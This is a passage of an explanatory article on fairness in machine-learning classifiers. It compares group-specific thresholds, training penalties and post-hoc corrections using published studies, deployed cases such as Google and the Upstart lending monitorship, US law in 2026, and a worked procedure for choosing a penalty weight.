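The developer trains an ordinary model and collects its scores for people whose group and true label are known, preferably people the model did not train on. The developer uses these scores and labels to calculate each group's error rates at every cut-off. For equal opportunity, the developer chooses one cut-off per group so that both groups have the same false negative rate, with as few errors overall as possible. Equalized odds may also require some random decisions, as in the exam example. In that case, Hardt and colleagues give a group two cut-offs. The model flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and a weighted coin toss decides the cases in between.

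A finite sample may not allow exact equality. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) describe a sample with two positive examples in one group and three in the other. The first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the model finds all the positives or none.

A relaxed version lets the groups differ by up to a chosen gap, r. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to find the best cut-offs for any r. Their method chooses a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each group so as to minimise the total, over all groups, of

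share of everyone who is a negative in the group × its false positive rate + share of everyone who is a positive in the group × its false negative rate

No two groups may differ by more than r in either rate, and each group's pair of rates must be achievable by applying one cut-off, or a random mix of two, to its scores. The total and both restrictions are linear, so standard linear programming software finds the answer quickly. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration, allowing a gap of five points removed the need for random decisions.

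The number r is easier to interpret than λ, because r = 0.05 always means five percentage points, however the developer scales the loss. Setting r and setting λ can produce the same model. In the population with normally distributed scores, r = 0.11 gives cut-offs of 1.12 for group A and 1.48 for group B, which also minimise error plus penalty at λ = 0.054.

### Why thresholds can be enough

That agreement follows from a theorem that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016. The best score a model could produce is each person's true probability of being positive, given their features and group. The theorem shows that some rule using only this score and the person's group meets the fairness criterion and is at least as accurate as any other classifier that meets it.

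A classifier that satisfies equalized odds can be replaced by an equally accurate and fair rule that uses only a patient's group and probability of illness. The new rule gives each patient the decision that the classifier makes about a randomly chosen patient with the same group and probability. Among such patients, the other features carry no further information about who is ill, so each group's error rates stay the same.

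Ordinary training already tries to estimate these probabilities, so in principle a developer loses nothing by ignoring fairness until after training. Real scores are only estimates, and a second theorem bounds the extra loss this causes. Let d be the largest difference, over both groups, both labels and every cut-off, between the share of people who exceed the cut-off on the estimated score and the share who exceed it on the true probability. Thresholds on the estimated score then have an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the best possible.

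This guarantee is loose. Even at d = 0.01, it allows 2.8 extra points of error, more than the 1.9 points of accuracy that Bechavod and Ligett's penalty lost on COMPAS. Experiments are needed to tell whether thresholds do as well as a penalty in practice, though the theorem explains why they could.

### Where thresholds fail

Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which thresholds do no better than chance. One version has the same structure as Bechavod and Ligett's artificial dataset, where group membership matches the label 90% of the time and one other feature 80%. If half the people are positive, and the two are unrelated among people with the same label, the true probabilities are:

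| Group | Other feature | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 3% |

The model with the fewest errors predicts positive for everyone in group 1 and negative for everyone in group 0. If the developer keeps only these decisions and tries to correct them, the only way to equalise the error rates is to ignore the decisions, because everyone in a group has the same one. Ignoring them gives 50% error. A model that uses only the other feature has 20% error and no gap in error rates.

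The failure comes from discarding the probabilities. With the scores in the table, a cut-off of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 flags exactly the people whose other feature is 1, and recovers the model with 20% error. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that researchers use "post-processing" to mean both correcting decisions and setting cut-offs on scores. According to the paper, either can always reach equalized odds, and cut-offs are optimal when the scores are the true probabilities.

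Scores can also lack the information that thresholds need. In their second example, Woodworth and colleagues allow only simple linear models, such as those with very few features. If the model may use only one of the two features, ordinary training picks group membership because it is the better predictor. The scores then contain no information about the other feature, so no choice of thresholds can recover it. A penalty or constraint during training would lead the model to use the other feature instead.

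Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a method that works in general has to consider fairness during training. Their own procedure also includes a correction afterwards: it trains under an approximate constraint on one half of the data, then uses the other half to reduce the remaining gap.

### Unprocessing

Penalised models are hard to compare with group-specific thresholds because the two may use different scores and leave different gaps in error rates between groups. Cruz and Hardt address the first problem by "unprocessing" each model. They keep its scores, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy. That accuracy measures how good the scores are.

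For example, suppose two models have scores that are normally distributed in the population. Model P is trained without a penalty, and its scores average 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. Model Q is trained with a penalty and has no gap in false negative rates between groups, but suppose the penalty has also made its scores less informative, so that ill patients average only 1.8.

| Model | Accuracy | False negative gap |
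|---|---|---|
| P, ordinary training | 86.5% | 22 points |
| Q, trained with a penalty | 82.9% | 0 |
| Q, unprocessed | 84.4% | 26 points |
| P, with cut-offs that close the gap | 85.2% | 0 |

Accuracy differs by about 3.5 points between the first two rows. Unprocessing shows that about 2 of those points come from Q's poorer scores and about 1.5 from closing the gap using those scores. Group-specific thresholds on P's scores close the gap with a loss of a little over 1 point, so the remaining 2.3 points or so come from using this particular penalty rather than from equal opportunity itself.

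### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt applied this idea to about 11,000 models on 11 evaluation tasks, drawn from six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Five of the datasets come from the American Community Survey, with race as the group attribute. The researchers ran each of these twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. The sixth is a survey of medical expenditure. They left out COMPAS and German credit because both have known faults.

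They combined four ordinary types of model (logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods change the data, one by removing its correlation with group membership and the other by learning a new representation of it. Two more, exponentiated gradient and grid search, repeatedly reweight the training examples to enforce a limit on the gap. The last, FairGBM, builds a similar limit into gradient boosting. They trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times per task with randomly chosen settings.

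For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. Then they set group-specific thresholds on that model's scores for every value of r in steps of one point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

On every task, the thresholds matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Ordinary gradient boosting did not always supply the scores, however:

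| Task | Records | Source of the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting |
| Travel time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting on data without the correlation |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting on data without the correlation |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search |

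In three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt argue that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores, because unprocessing would have shown if they had not. They suggest that extra computing may be one reason, as exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. Another possible reason is that a penalty can protect against overfitting, as Islam and colleagues found.

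Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs, and the two that change the data did poorly. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (January 2026) also found a disadvantage to changing the data. They developed a new way of doing so, but two methods applied during training, including a penalty on the dependence between predictions and group, had slightly more efficient trade-off curves. Their plots compare AUC with differences in selection rates, not error rates, but the result is more credible because it goes against their own method. They still see a use for changing the data, because an organisation that shares data cannot control how others train on it.

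### How far the result reaches

The experiment is strong evidence that, on large tables, much of the accuracy lost in penalty sweeps is avoidable when developers can use group-specific thresholds. If a penalty lowers accuracy by five points and thresholds on a good ordinary model lower it by two, the whole five-point loss can't be attributed to fairness.

The study's five methods did not include the average-score penalty, the covariance penalty or MinDiff, although the constraints are closely related to them. A penalty that improved the scores themselves could still do better, as grid search did on one task before thresholding.

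Choosing the starting model by accuracy can also fail. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, a model that uses only group membership is 90% accurate. A model that uses only the other feature is 80% accurate, but unprocessing raises this to 90% by flagging all of group 1 and none of group 0. Although the two models then tie on accuracy, equalising error rates between the groups gives 50% error with the first and 20% with the second. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data. They suggest that gradient boosting on tabular data already gives scores close to the true probabilities, as the theorem requires.

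They did not test images or text, where that condition is less certain. Sakata and Fukuchi provide some evidence on photographs, though for demographic parity rather than error rates. They compared EPO and FairBiNN, which retrain the model for every balance between accuracy and fairness, with thresholds applied to an ordinary model. They also developed Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), which trains once and sets the balance afterwards with thresholds.

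GFB uses the fact that a stricter fairness limit moves the cut-offs further and changes more decisions. Suppose a group's fairest cut-off is 0.65 and its most accurate is 0.5. If the developer relaxes the limit slightly and the cut-off drops to 0.63, people who score 0.64 get the more accurate decision back, but people who score 0.55 do not. The first small relaxation therefore recovers more accuracy if many people score close to 0.65. GFB trains the model to place scores there, and a second term in the objective keeps the predictions accurate.

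The table shows the area between each method's results and the worst corner of the plot, where accuracy is low and the gap is large. A larger area is better. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Dataset | Thresholds on an ordinary model | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
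| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Plain thresholds did better than both retraining methods on Adult, worse than both on UTKFace and COMPAS, and fell between them on CelebA. On a second measure, which counts a method's poor settings against it, thresholds beat both retraining methods on all four datasets. Neither approach is clearly better here, unlike in Cruz and Hardt's results on census tables. GFB improved on plain thresholds on every dataset, although the gain on Adult is well within the variation between runs. It works with two groups and needs to know each person's group. Sakata and Fukuchi leave equalized odds to future work.

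### Deciding without knowing the group

Group-specific thresholds require the developer to know each person's group when making a decision. Ţifrea and colleagues point out that this is often impractical, and give the example of asking people for their ethnicity before predicting their credit score. Such thresholds can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

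Training with a penalty requires group labels, but the finished model can apply the same formula to everyone. Suppose that in Woodworth and colleagues' example the model sees a postcode that reveals the group, instead of the group itself, and the developer is not allowed to set separate cut-offs. Ordinary training would produce a model that relies on the postcode, and no single cut-off on its scores of 97%, 69%, 31% and 3% would give both groups the same error rates unless it flagged everyone or nobody. A strong enough penalty would make the model use the other feature instead and close both gaps, as it did in Bechavod and Ligett's experiment. Whether a particular law allows a developer to use group labels in training is a separate question.

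The fair comparison also changes when the developer does not know which group each person belongs to. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds require that information, so their frontier may be out of reach for any method without it, and a penalised model that falls short of the frontier is not necessarily a bad one.

One workaround is to guess each person's group from their other features and set cut-offs by the guessed group. Ţifrea and colleagues mention ethical objections to such guesses and note that biased data can harm the guesses. The workaround may also fail. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, tested an equivalent method for predicting a quantity, with demographic parity as the criterion. The method guessed each person's group and applied that group's correction, but it generally failed to make the groups' predictions match because errors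 in the guesses carried over into the correction.

### Adding the penalty afterwards

FRAPPÉ, the method that Ţifrea and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines features of both approaches. It leaves the original model alone and trains a small correction to add to its output:

fair output = original output + correction

The correction is a function of the same features that the model uses, so it does not need to know anyone's group when the model is in use. For a classifier, the outputs are log-odds. To train the correction, the developer minimises

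distance from the original outputs + λ × penalty

The penalty can be any that developers use in ordinary penalised training, such as MinDiff. The first term needs no true labels because it only compares the new outputs with the old ones.

For simple models, this gives the same answer as training with the penalty from the start. Linear regression shows why. Let f₀ be the prediction of the ordinary model, which minimises the average squared error, and let f be the prediction of any other linear model with the same features. Then, on the training data,

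average (y − f)² = average (y − f₀)² + average (f − f₀)²

The ordinary model's errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so the cross term is zero. The first term on the right does not depend on f. Minimising the prediction error plus λ times a penalty is therefore the same as minimising the distance from f₀ plus λ times that penalty, and varying λ traces the same curve either way. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, using a distance measure suited to each model.

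The proof does not cover neural networks, so the paper tested them in experiments. With penalties for equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity, FRAPPÉ's trade-off curves were similar to those from penalised training, even when the correction was only a linear model and the original a three-layer network. Producing MinDiff's curve on Adult took 85 minutes with penalised training and 12 with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train the original model. To change λ or the fairness criterion, a developer has to retrain only the correction.

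FRAPPÉ also works with models that cannot learn from a penalty by gradient descent, such as random forests. For these, Ţifrea and colleagues compared it with FairProjection, an earlier correction method that does use group membership. On four datasets, FRAPPÉ reduced the average gap in the two error rates by 32% to 53% more than FairProjection did, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%.

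A correction that leaves out group membership can still be related to it. On Adult, where the groups were men and women, the correction correlated with gender. Among people of the same gender, it also tended to correlate with marital status and relationship, which help to predict income. Ţifrea and colleagues regard this as an advantage over a correction that can only shift everyone in a group together. But because two people of the same gender can receive different corrections, the concerns about reordering people within a group apply here as they do to other penalties.

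The main evidence against FRAPPÉ comes from Generali Lince and colleagues (May 2026), who used it as a baseline on two regression tasks, again with demographic parity as the criterion. The tasks were predicting the first-year grades of 20,649 law students and the violent crime rate in 1,994 American communities. As they strengthened the penalty, FRAPPÉ's squared error rose, but the groups' predictions never reached parity. Their own method, which calculates the corrected predictions from a formula and then fits a model to them, matched or outperformed FRAPPÉ.

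Generali Lince and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. This is compatible with the equivalence proof, which shows that the two objectives have the same best solution but not that gradient descent will find it. Ţifrea and colleagues had also reported large variation between runs in one experiment, and attributed it to a penalty that is difficult to optimise. The 2026 result does not cover classification or error-rate gaps, and a team testing a rival method may not tune it as carefully as its own. Still, a developer who uses FRAPPÉ should check that the gap on held-out data closes as λ rises.

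## Evidence from systems in use

Organisations that run live systems have less freedom to choose a remedy than researchers working with public datasets. They face practical and legal limits on using group membership, and a fixed budget may restrict how many people they can select. Google tried a penalty on a classifier inside one of its products, a university team working with government agencies used group-specific thresholds, and the firm that monitored the lending company Upstart searched for a replacement model.

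Many developers never measure the gap in error rates between groups. Researchers interviewed 26 practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). At most three used explicit fairness measures such as equalized odds, while 11 relied on standard measures such as accuracy, which would not reveal the gap in the screening model.

### A penalty inside a Google product

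*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. Google acts against items whose scores pass a cut-off, so a false positive harms a user who followed the rules. The researchers therefore divided the false positive rate for each of two user groups by the rate for everyone else, so that a ratio of 1 means no gap.

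The team could not set a separate threshold for each group because most users had not shared their demographic details. A few had, so the team could still train the model with a penalty for unequal error rates and measure the gap between groups.

Human raters scored a sample of items, and the average rating served as the true label. One group had more acceptable items close to the policy's limit, where the raters were unsure. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of clearly acceptable items and 20% of borderline ones in both groups. If half of one group's acceptable items and a tenth of the other's are borderline, the false positive rates are 10.5% and 2.9%, a ratio of 3.6. The team's measure, "conditional equality", compares items with similar ratings and then averages the results, which would give a ratio of 1 here.

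Using the ratings to allow for hard cases is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the raters. If they doubted one group's acceptable items more often out of prejudice, the measure would not count the same pattern in the model's errors as unfair. Beutel and colleagues assumed that the ratings were unbiased.

They report ratios of 5.3 and 2.18 for the original linear model when they introduce the problem, but 2.62 and 1.76 when they begin their experiments, probably because the later figures take the ratings into account. They averaged the results of ten training runs for each model.

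| Model | Ratio, group 1 | Ratio, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Small neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Network with adversarial training | 1.04 | Not given |
| Network with penalty for group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with penalties for both groups | Not given | 1.11 |

The paper gives two different figures for group 2 with the unpenalised network. The team's correlation penalty matched adversarial training, and they preferred the penalty because adversarial training was unstable. Han and colleagues also found it unstable on benchmark data.

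Most of the improvement for group 1 came from replacing the linear model with a network, before the penalty. That change removed nearly three quarters of the group's excess false positives and lowered the group's own false positive rate. This supports Chen and colleagues' advice to improve the model before giving up accuracy.

Group 2 did less well. The network raised false positive rates for both the group and other users, and the penalties did not lower the group's rate. The ratio of the group's rate to other users' rate must therefore have fallen because other users' rate rose, which is levelling down.

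Beutel and colleagues do not report overall accuracy, the penalty weight they used or the effect on false negatives, so the loss in performance from closing the gap is unknown. It could have been large, as it was when Prost and colleagues later used a correlation penalty on census data.

### Short lists in public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three of its four cases used models the researchers had built with agencies in Kansas, California and El Salvador. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

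| Setting | Predicted outcome | Share with outcome | Places on list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| El Salvador | Student not returning next year | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age and other students |
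| DonorsChoose | Project not funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The team judged each model by its precision, the share of people on the list who went on to have the outcome. They measured fairness by comparing the groups' true positive rates.

To equalise these rates, they ranked the people in each group by score and recorded, for each person, the share of the group's positives found by that point in the ranking. They then merged the rankings in order of that share and filled the list from the top, which set the number of places for each group. They applied those numbers to people from a later period, so the test allowed for changes over time.

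Without the adjustment, every setting had a large disparity. In Johnson County, the true positive rate for white people was 40–100% higher than for Black people, depending on the period. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, also improved but varied more. In all four settings, average precision changed by less than one percentage point.

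None of these changes was statistically significant, but that does not prove the true loss was zero. One percentage point of precision is five people on a list of 500 and 100 students on El Salvador's list. Even so, the loss is small given how large the disparities were.

An invented example shows why a short list can be adjusted with little loss of precision. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups will return to jail. A shared cut-off gives 300 places to group A and 200 to group B, and half of the people listed in each group will return. The list reaches 15% of the people in A who will return and 10% of those in B, a ratio of 1.5. The last people listed in each group have similar risks because they are near the same cut-off, so moving 50 places from A to B might lose 26 people who will return and gain 24. The list would then reach 12.4% in each group, and precision would fall from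 50% to 49.6%.

The false negative rates were 85% and 90%, so the ratio of 1.5 reflects a gap of only five percentage points. A hospital that classifies everyone may start with a much wider gap, as in the screening model, and closing it takes larger changes.

Rodolfa and colleagues similarly suggest that positives are common near a high cut-off, so a small shift in the cut-off adds enough of them to close the gap, while a longer list would need larger shifts. They also expect a larger loss of accuracy where the features predict much less well for one group. They did not test either idea fully, and in Johnson County the adjustment barely changed precision at any list length they tried.

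One test applied Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint to the false negative rate. A list of the 500 highest scores from the constrained model was no fairer than one from an ordinary model. The constraint narrows the gap between groups at the model's own decision boundary, but a 500-place list has a much higher cut-off. A penalty could fail in the same way, so a developer who needs a short list should measure the gap at the cut-off the list will use.

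The fairness results come from historical records. A four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed the San Jose model's predictions, and a trial in Johnson County was still running when the team wrote the paper. Neither trial provides error rates from before and after a programme started using the adjusted lists.

### The search for a fairer lending model

Upstart's platform uses data that include applicants' education to predict who will default or repay early, and banks and investors fund the loans. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data could disadvantage communities of colour. They and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

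US credit law treats the use of race, or a close stand-in for it, in a lending model as intentional discrimination, which rules out race-specific thresholds. The monitor applied a separate legal concept, disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally harm a group. The first step is to establish whether a model causes such harm, and the second is to establish whether it serves a legitimate business need. A lender whose model does both may still be breaking the law if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

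In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, measured harm by dividing a group's approval rate by that of white applicants. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, the ratio is 0.85. The monitor looked for alternatives to the model when the ratio was below 0.90, which was true only for Black applicants. The ratio compares approvals rather than errors, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

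The monitor generated alternative models without a penalty, by dropping different combinations of variables and changing the model's settings. It compared their accuracy using Upstart's error measure, whose definition is confidential. Most were too inaccurate or no fairer, and the monitor concentrated on two.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
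| Approval ratio, Black applicants | Improved | Rose to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly from either model while its partners bore the loss. The profit estimates are based on the assumption that the predictions of Upstart's existing model are correct, which makes any model whose predictions differ look worse. The monitor doubted that assumption because all three models had predicted too many defaults on earlier loans, Model 4 by the smallest margin.

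### How much predictive loss is too much

The monitor used the uncertainty in the existing model's accuracy to decide which alternatives were accurate enough. In five-fold cross-validation on the loan records, the model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, so an alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher would serve the business as well. Model 2 met this standard and Model 4 did not.

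Upstart objected that one should compare the two models on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on the five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The standard error of the existing model's average is about 7 points, which is more than the 5-point difference, so the alternative would pass the monitor's test. But the alternative is worse on every part, so the loss of accuracy is probably real.

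Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor correctly replied that a real difference can be too small to matter in practice, but the width of the interval does not measure what matters to a lender. With 15 test results instead of five, the interval would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, while an alternative model's effect on profits would have stayed the same.

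A test on later loans gave the monitor some support. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data that ran to early 2021, so information from the test period may have lowered its error on the 2019 loans.

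In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warns that lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model if they accepted only alternatives at least as accurate as the existing one. Developers optimise the existing model for the chosen error measure, so a fairer one will usually score slightly worse. Some lenders instead set a limit in advance on the loss of accuracy they will accept, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy statistic.

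The parties never agreed on a rule. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because investors are sensitive to errors about risk. It had updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 never went into use. Upstart did adopt nearly all the other recommendations. It told the monitor that it had developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing, which was the closest it came to a fairness penalty. It planned to use this method only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, and the monitor did not check how well it worked.

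### US law in late 2026

The monitor's 10-point rule was a prediction of what a court might require. At the time, federal regulators also expected lenders to look for alternatives. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer credit law, had required Upstart to research them under an agreement.

In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) reversed its position by publishing a final rule, effective 21 July, that amends the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use disparate impact under the Act. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, notes that the regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977.

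The rule changes the regulation but not the Act. In a note to clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

Housing loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. According to a further HUD notice, this was still a proposal in August 2026. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for recipients of federal money in December 2025.

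Intentional discrimination remains illegal under these laws, so race-specific thresholds are no easier to justify in lending than before. The August notice also argues that disparate-impact rules push organisations into "racial balancing". An opponent could make the same argument against penalising the gap in error rates between racial groups, even if the finished model never uses race.

### What the records leave out

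None of the three cases includes results for a full range of penalty weights, so they give only individual points on trade-off curves. Google's results do not show what a smaller weight would have achieved, the public-policy team aimed only for equal rates, and Upstart's monitor published details of just two alternatives.

Even those points are hard to interpret because the companies did not disclose their baselines. Google's final ratio of 1.05 could mean false positive rates of 10.5% and 10%, a gap of 0.5 percentage points, or rates of 0.105% and 0.1%, a gap of 0.005 points. Upstart withheld the level of its error measure, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rise of 4.8 points is a large or small share of the total.

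Lenders also see repayments only from people whose loans they approved. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 270 of them repay. If a fifth of the 700 rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender turned away 34% of the group's good borrowers. If half would have repaid, it turned away 56%. The lender's records look the same in both cases, so neither the lender nor a monitor can calculate this share, the false negative rate, without guessing. Approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject would provide an estimate, but would lead to some extra defaults.

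The same problem arises for housing inspections, where a violation normally enters the records only if an inspector visits. In Johnson County, the jail records cover everyone, whether or not they were on a list. But if outreach works, some people who would have returned to jail will not, and they will look like false positives in the records. A programme that helps one group more than another could then widen the measured gap.

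## How to choose the weight

A developer who has group labels and recorded outcomes can measure the whole trade-off curve, instead of the few points that Google and Upstart's monitor published, and choose a point on it. That choice requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which can't be determined from data.

### A procedure for the sweep

1. Decide which error rate to equalise and between which groups, and write down the rule for choosing λ. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and leave the test set alone until the last step.
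2. Train an unpenalised model and tune its other settings, such as its size and learning rate.
3. Train penalised models at values of λ that rise by a constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with at least five random seeds at each value.
4. Measure accuracy and each group's error rates on the validation data, average them over the seeds, and plot accuracy against each gap.
5. Discard any value of λ that another value dominates.
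6. Apply the rule from step 1 to the values that remain.
7. Measure the chosen model once on the test set, and report accuracy, each group's error rates and the uncertainty in them, whatever the results.

The grid is logarithmic because λ has no natural scale, and a penalty might start to matter at 0.01 or at 100. After a coarse sweep, the developer can add values where the gap changes fastest. If each group has its own weight, a full grid soon becomes too large, since ten values for each of three groups make 1,000 combinations. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* instead drew random combinations, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

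If a large network fits its training data perfectly, the sweep may show no effect at any weight. The developer should then try early stopping before concluding that the gap cannot be closed. If the developer is allowed to use group-specific thresholds, they should plot the curve for those thresholds on the same graph to see whether the penalty reduces accuracy more than necessary.

The organisation will use a single trained model, whose gap in error rates may be several points from the average over seeds. The last step should therefore be to test that particular model. Picking the seed with the smallest validation gap does not avoid the problem, since that gap may be small by chance.

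### Four rules and one sweep

Suppose the hospital tries a range of values for λ and measures the results on 10,000 validation patients. In this invented example, group A has 9,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are ill, and group B has 1,000, of whom 200 are ill.

| λ | Ill patients missed, A | Ill patients missed, B | False alarms | Accuracy | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 540 | 90.0% | 10 points |
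| 0.01 | 400 (20%) | 52 (26%) | 568 | 89.8% | 6 points |
| 0.03 | 410 (20.5%) | 51 (25.5%) | 589 | 89.5% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 430 (21.5%) | 49 (24.5%) | 601 | 89.2% | 3 points |
| 0.3 | 440 (22%) | 52 (26%) | 648 | 88.6% | 4 points |
| 1 | 500 (25%) | 52 (26%) | 748 | 87.0% | 1 point |

The hospital can discard λ = 0.3 because λ = 0.1 gives higher accuracy and a smaller gap. Four common rules then lead to four different weights.

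| Rule | Setting | Chosen λ | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest λ that meets a gap limit | At most 2 points | 1 | 87.0% | 1 point |
| Smallest gap within an accuracy budget | Lose at most 0.5 points | 0.03 | 89.5% | 5 points |
| Least estimated harm | A missed illness is as bad as 10 false alarms | 0.01 | 89.8% | 6 points |
| Bend of the curve | None | 0.1 | 89.2% | 3 points |

A gap limit is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't cap the loss of accuracy. Here it leads to levelling down. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 narrows the gap by two points, but the hospital misses 70 more ill patients in group A and three more in group B. A hospital that uses a gap limit should also set a minimum true positive rate for every group.

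An accuracy budget limits how much accuracy is lost, but accuracy may be a poor measure of what the hospital cares about, as it was in the kidney-disease study. People can also disagree about the size of the budget, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on one.

The harm rule weighs errors by how much they harm patients. If a missed illness is as bad as ten false alarms, the 460 missed illnesses and 540 false alarms at λ = 0 give a total harm of 10 × 460 + 540 = 5,140. The total falls to 5,088 at λ = 0.01, then rises to 5,199, 5,391 and 6,268 at λ = 1. If a missed illness were only as bad as three false alarms, the total would be lowest with no penalty.

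This calculation gives no importance to the gap itself. For λ = 0.1 to be best, the hospital would have to regard a missed illness in group B as about 11 times as harmful as one in group A. If the hospital also valued reducing the gap, λ = 0.1 would be best if closing the gap by one point were worth slightly more than 100 false alarms. The hospital should apply such values to the measured results instead of using them as λ in training, because λ exactly sets the trade-off between errors and the gap only in the ideal objective.

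The bend is the point where further reductions in the gap start to lower accuracy much more. One common way to find it is to compare each model's share of the total gap reduction with its share of the total accuracy loss. At λ = 0.1, the model has 78% of the gap reduction and 27% of the accuracy loss. The difference, 51 percentage points, is the largest in the sweep, so the bend by this measure is at λ = 0.1.

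The position of the bend depends on where the sweep stops. Suppose the hospital also tried λ = 10 and got a model that flags nobody, with 78% accuracy and no gap. Measured against this end point, λ = 1 achieves 90% of the gap reduction with 25% of the accuracy loss, while λ = 0.1 achieves 70% with 7%. The bend moves to λ = 1, even though the earlier results are unchanged.

### Where the value judgement lies

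Steps 2 to 7 are measurement and arithmetic. Step 1 involves value judgements about which errors matter, which groups to compare, which rule to use and what number to put in it. Making these choices before the sweep matters because a developer who has seen the six rows could find a defensible rule to justify any of four weights.

A rule that picks the weight automatically still involves a judgement. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) wanted to choose settings using only training and validation data, as a developer must. They ranked the candidates by prediction loss and separately by their worst breach of the fairness limits. They then compared candidates on the worse of their two ranks and chose the best, breaking ties by loss. This guarantees that no other candidate is better on both measures. They tried several such rules and found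 none that was perfect.

Applying the rule to the hospital's sweep, with the gap in place of the breach, gives a tie between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.1, and the rule selects 0.03 because its accuracy is higher. If the hospital added two larger weights with even smaller gaps and lower accuracy, the rule would select 0.1. The selected weight therefore depends partly on which weights the developer chooses to test.

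The kidney-disease study chose its penalty weights with a score to minimise:

α × (gap ÷ unpenalised gap) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost ÷ (unpenalised accuracy − 50%))

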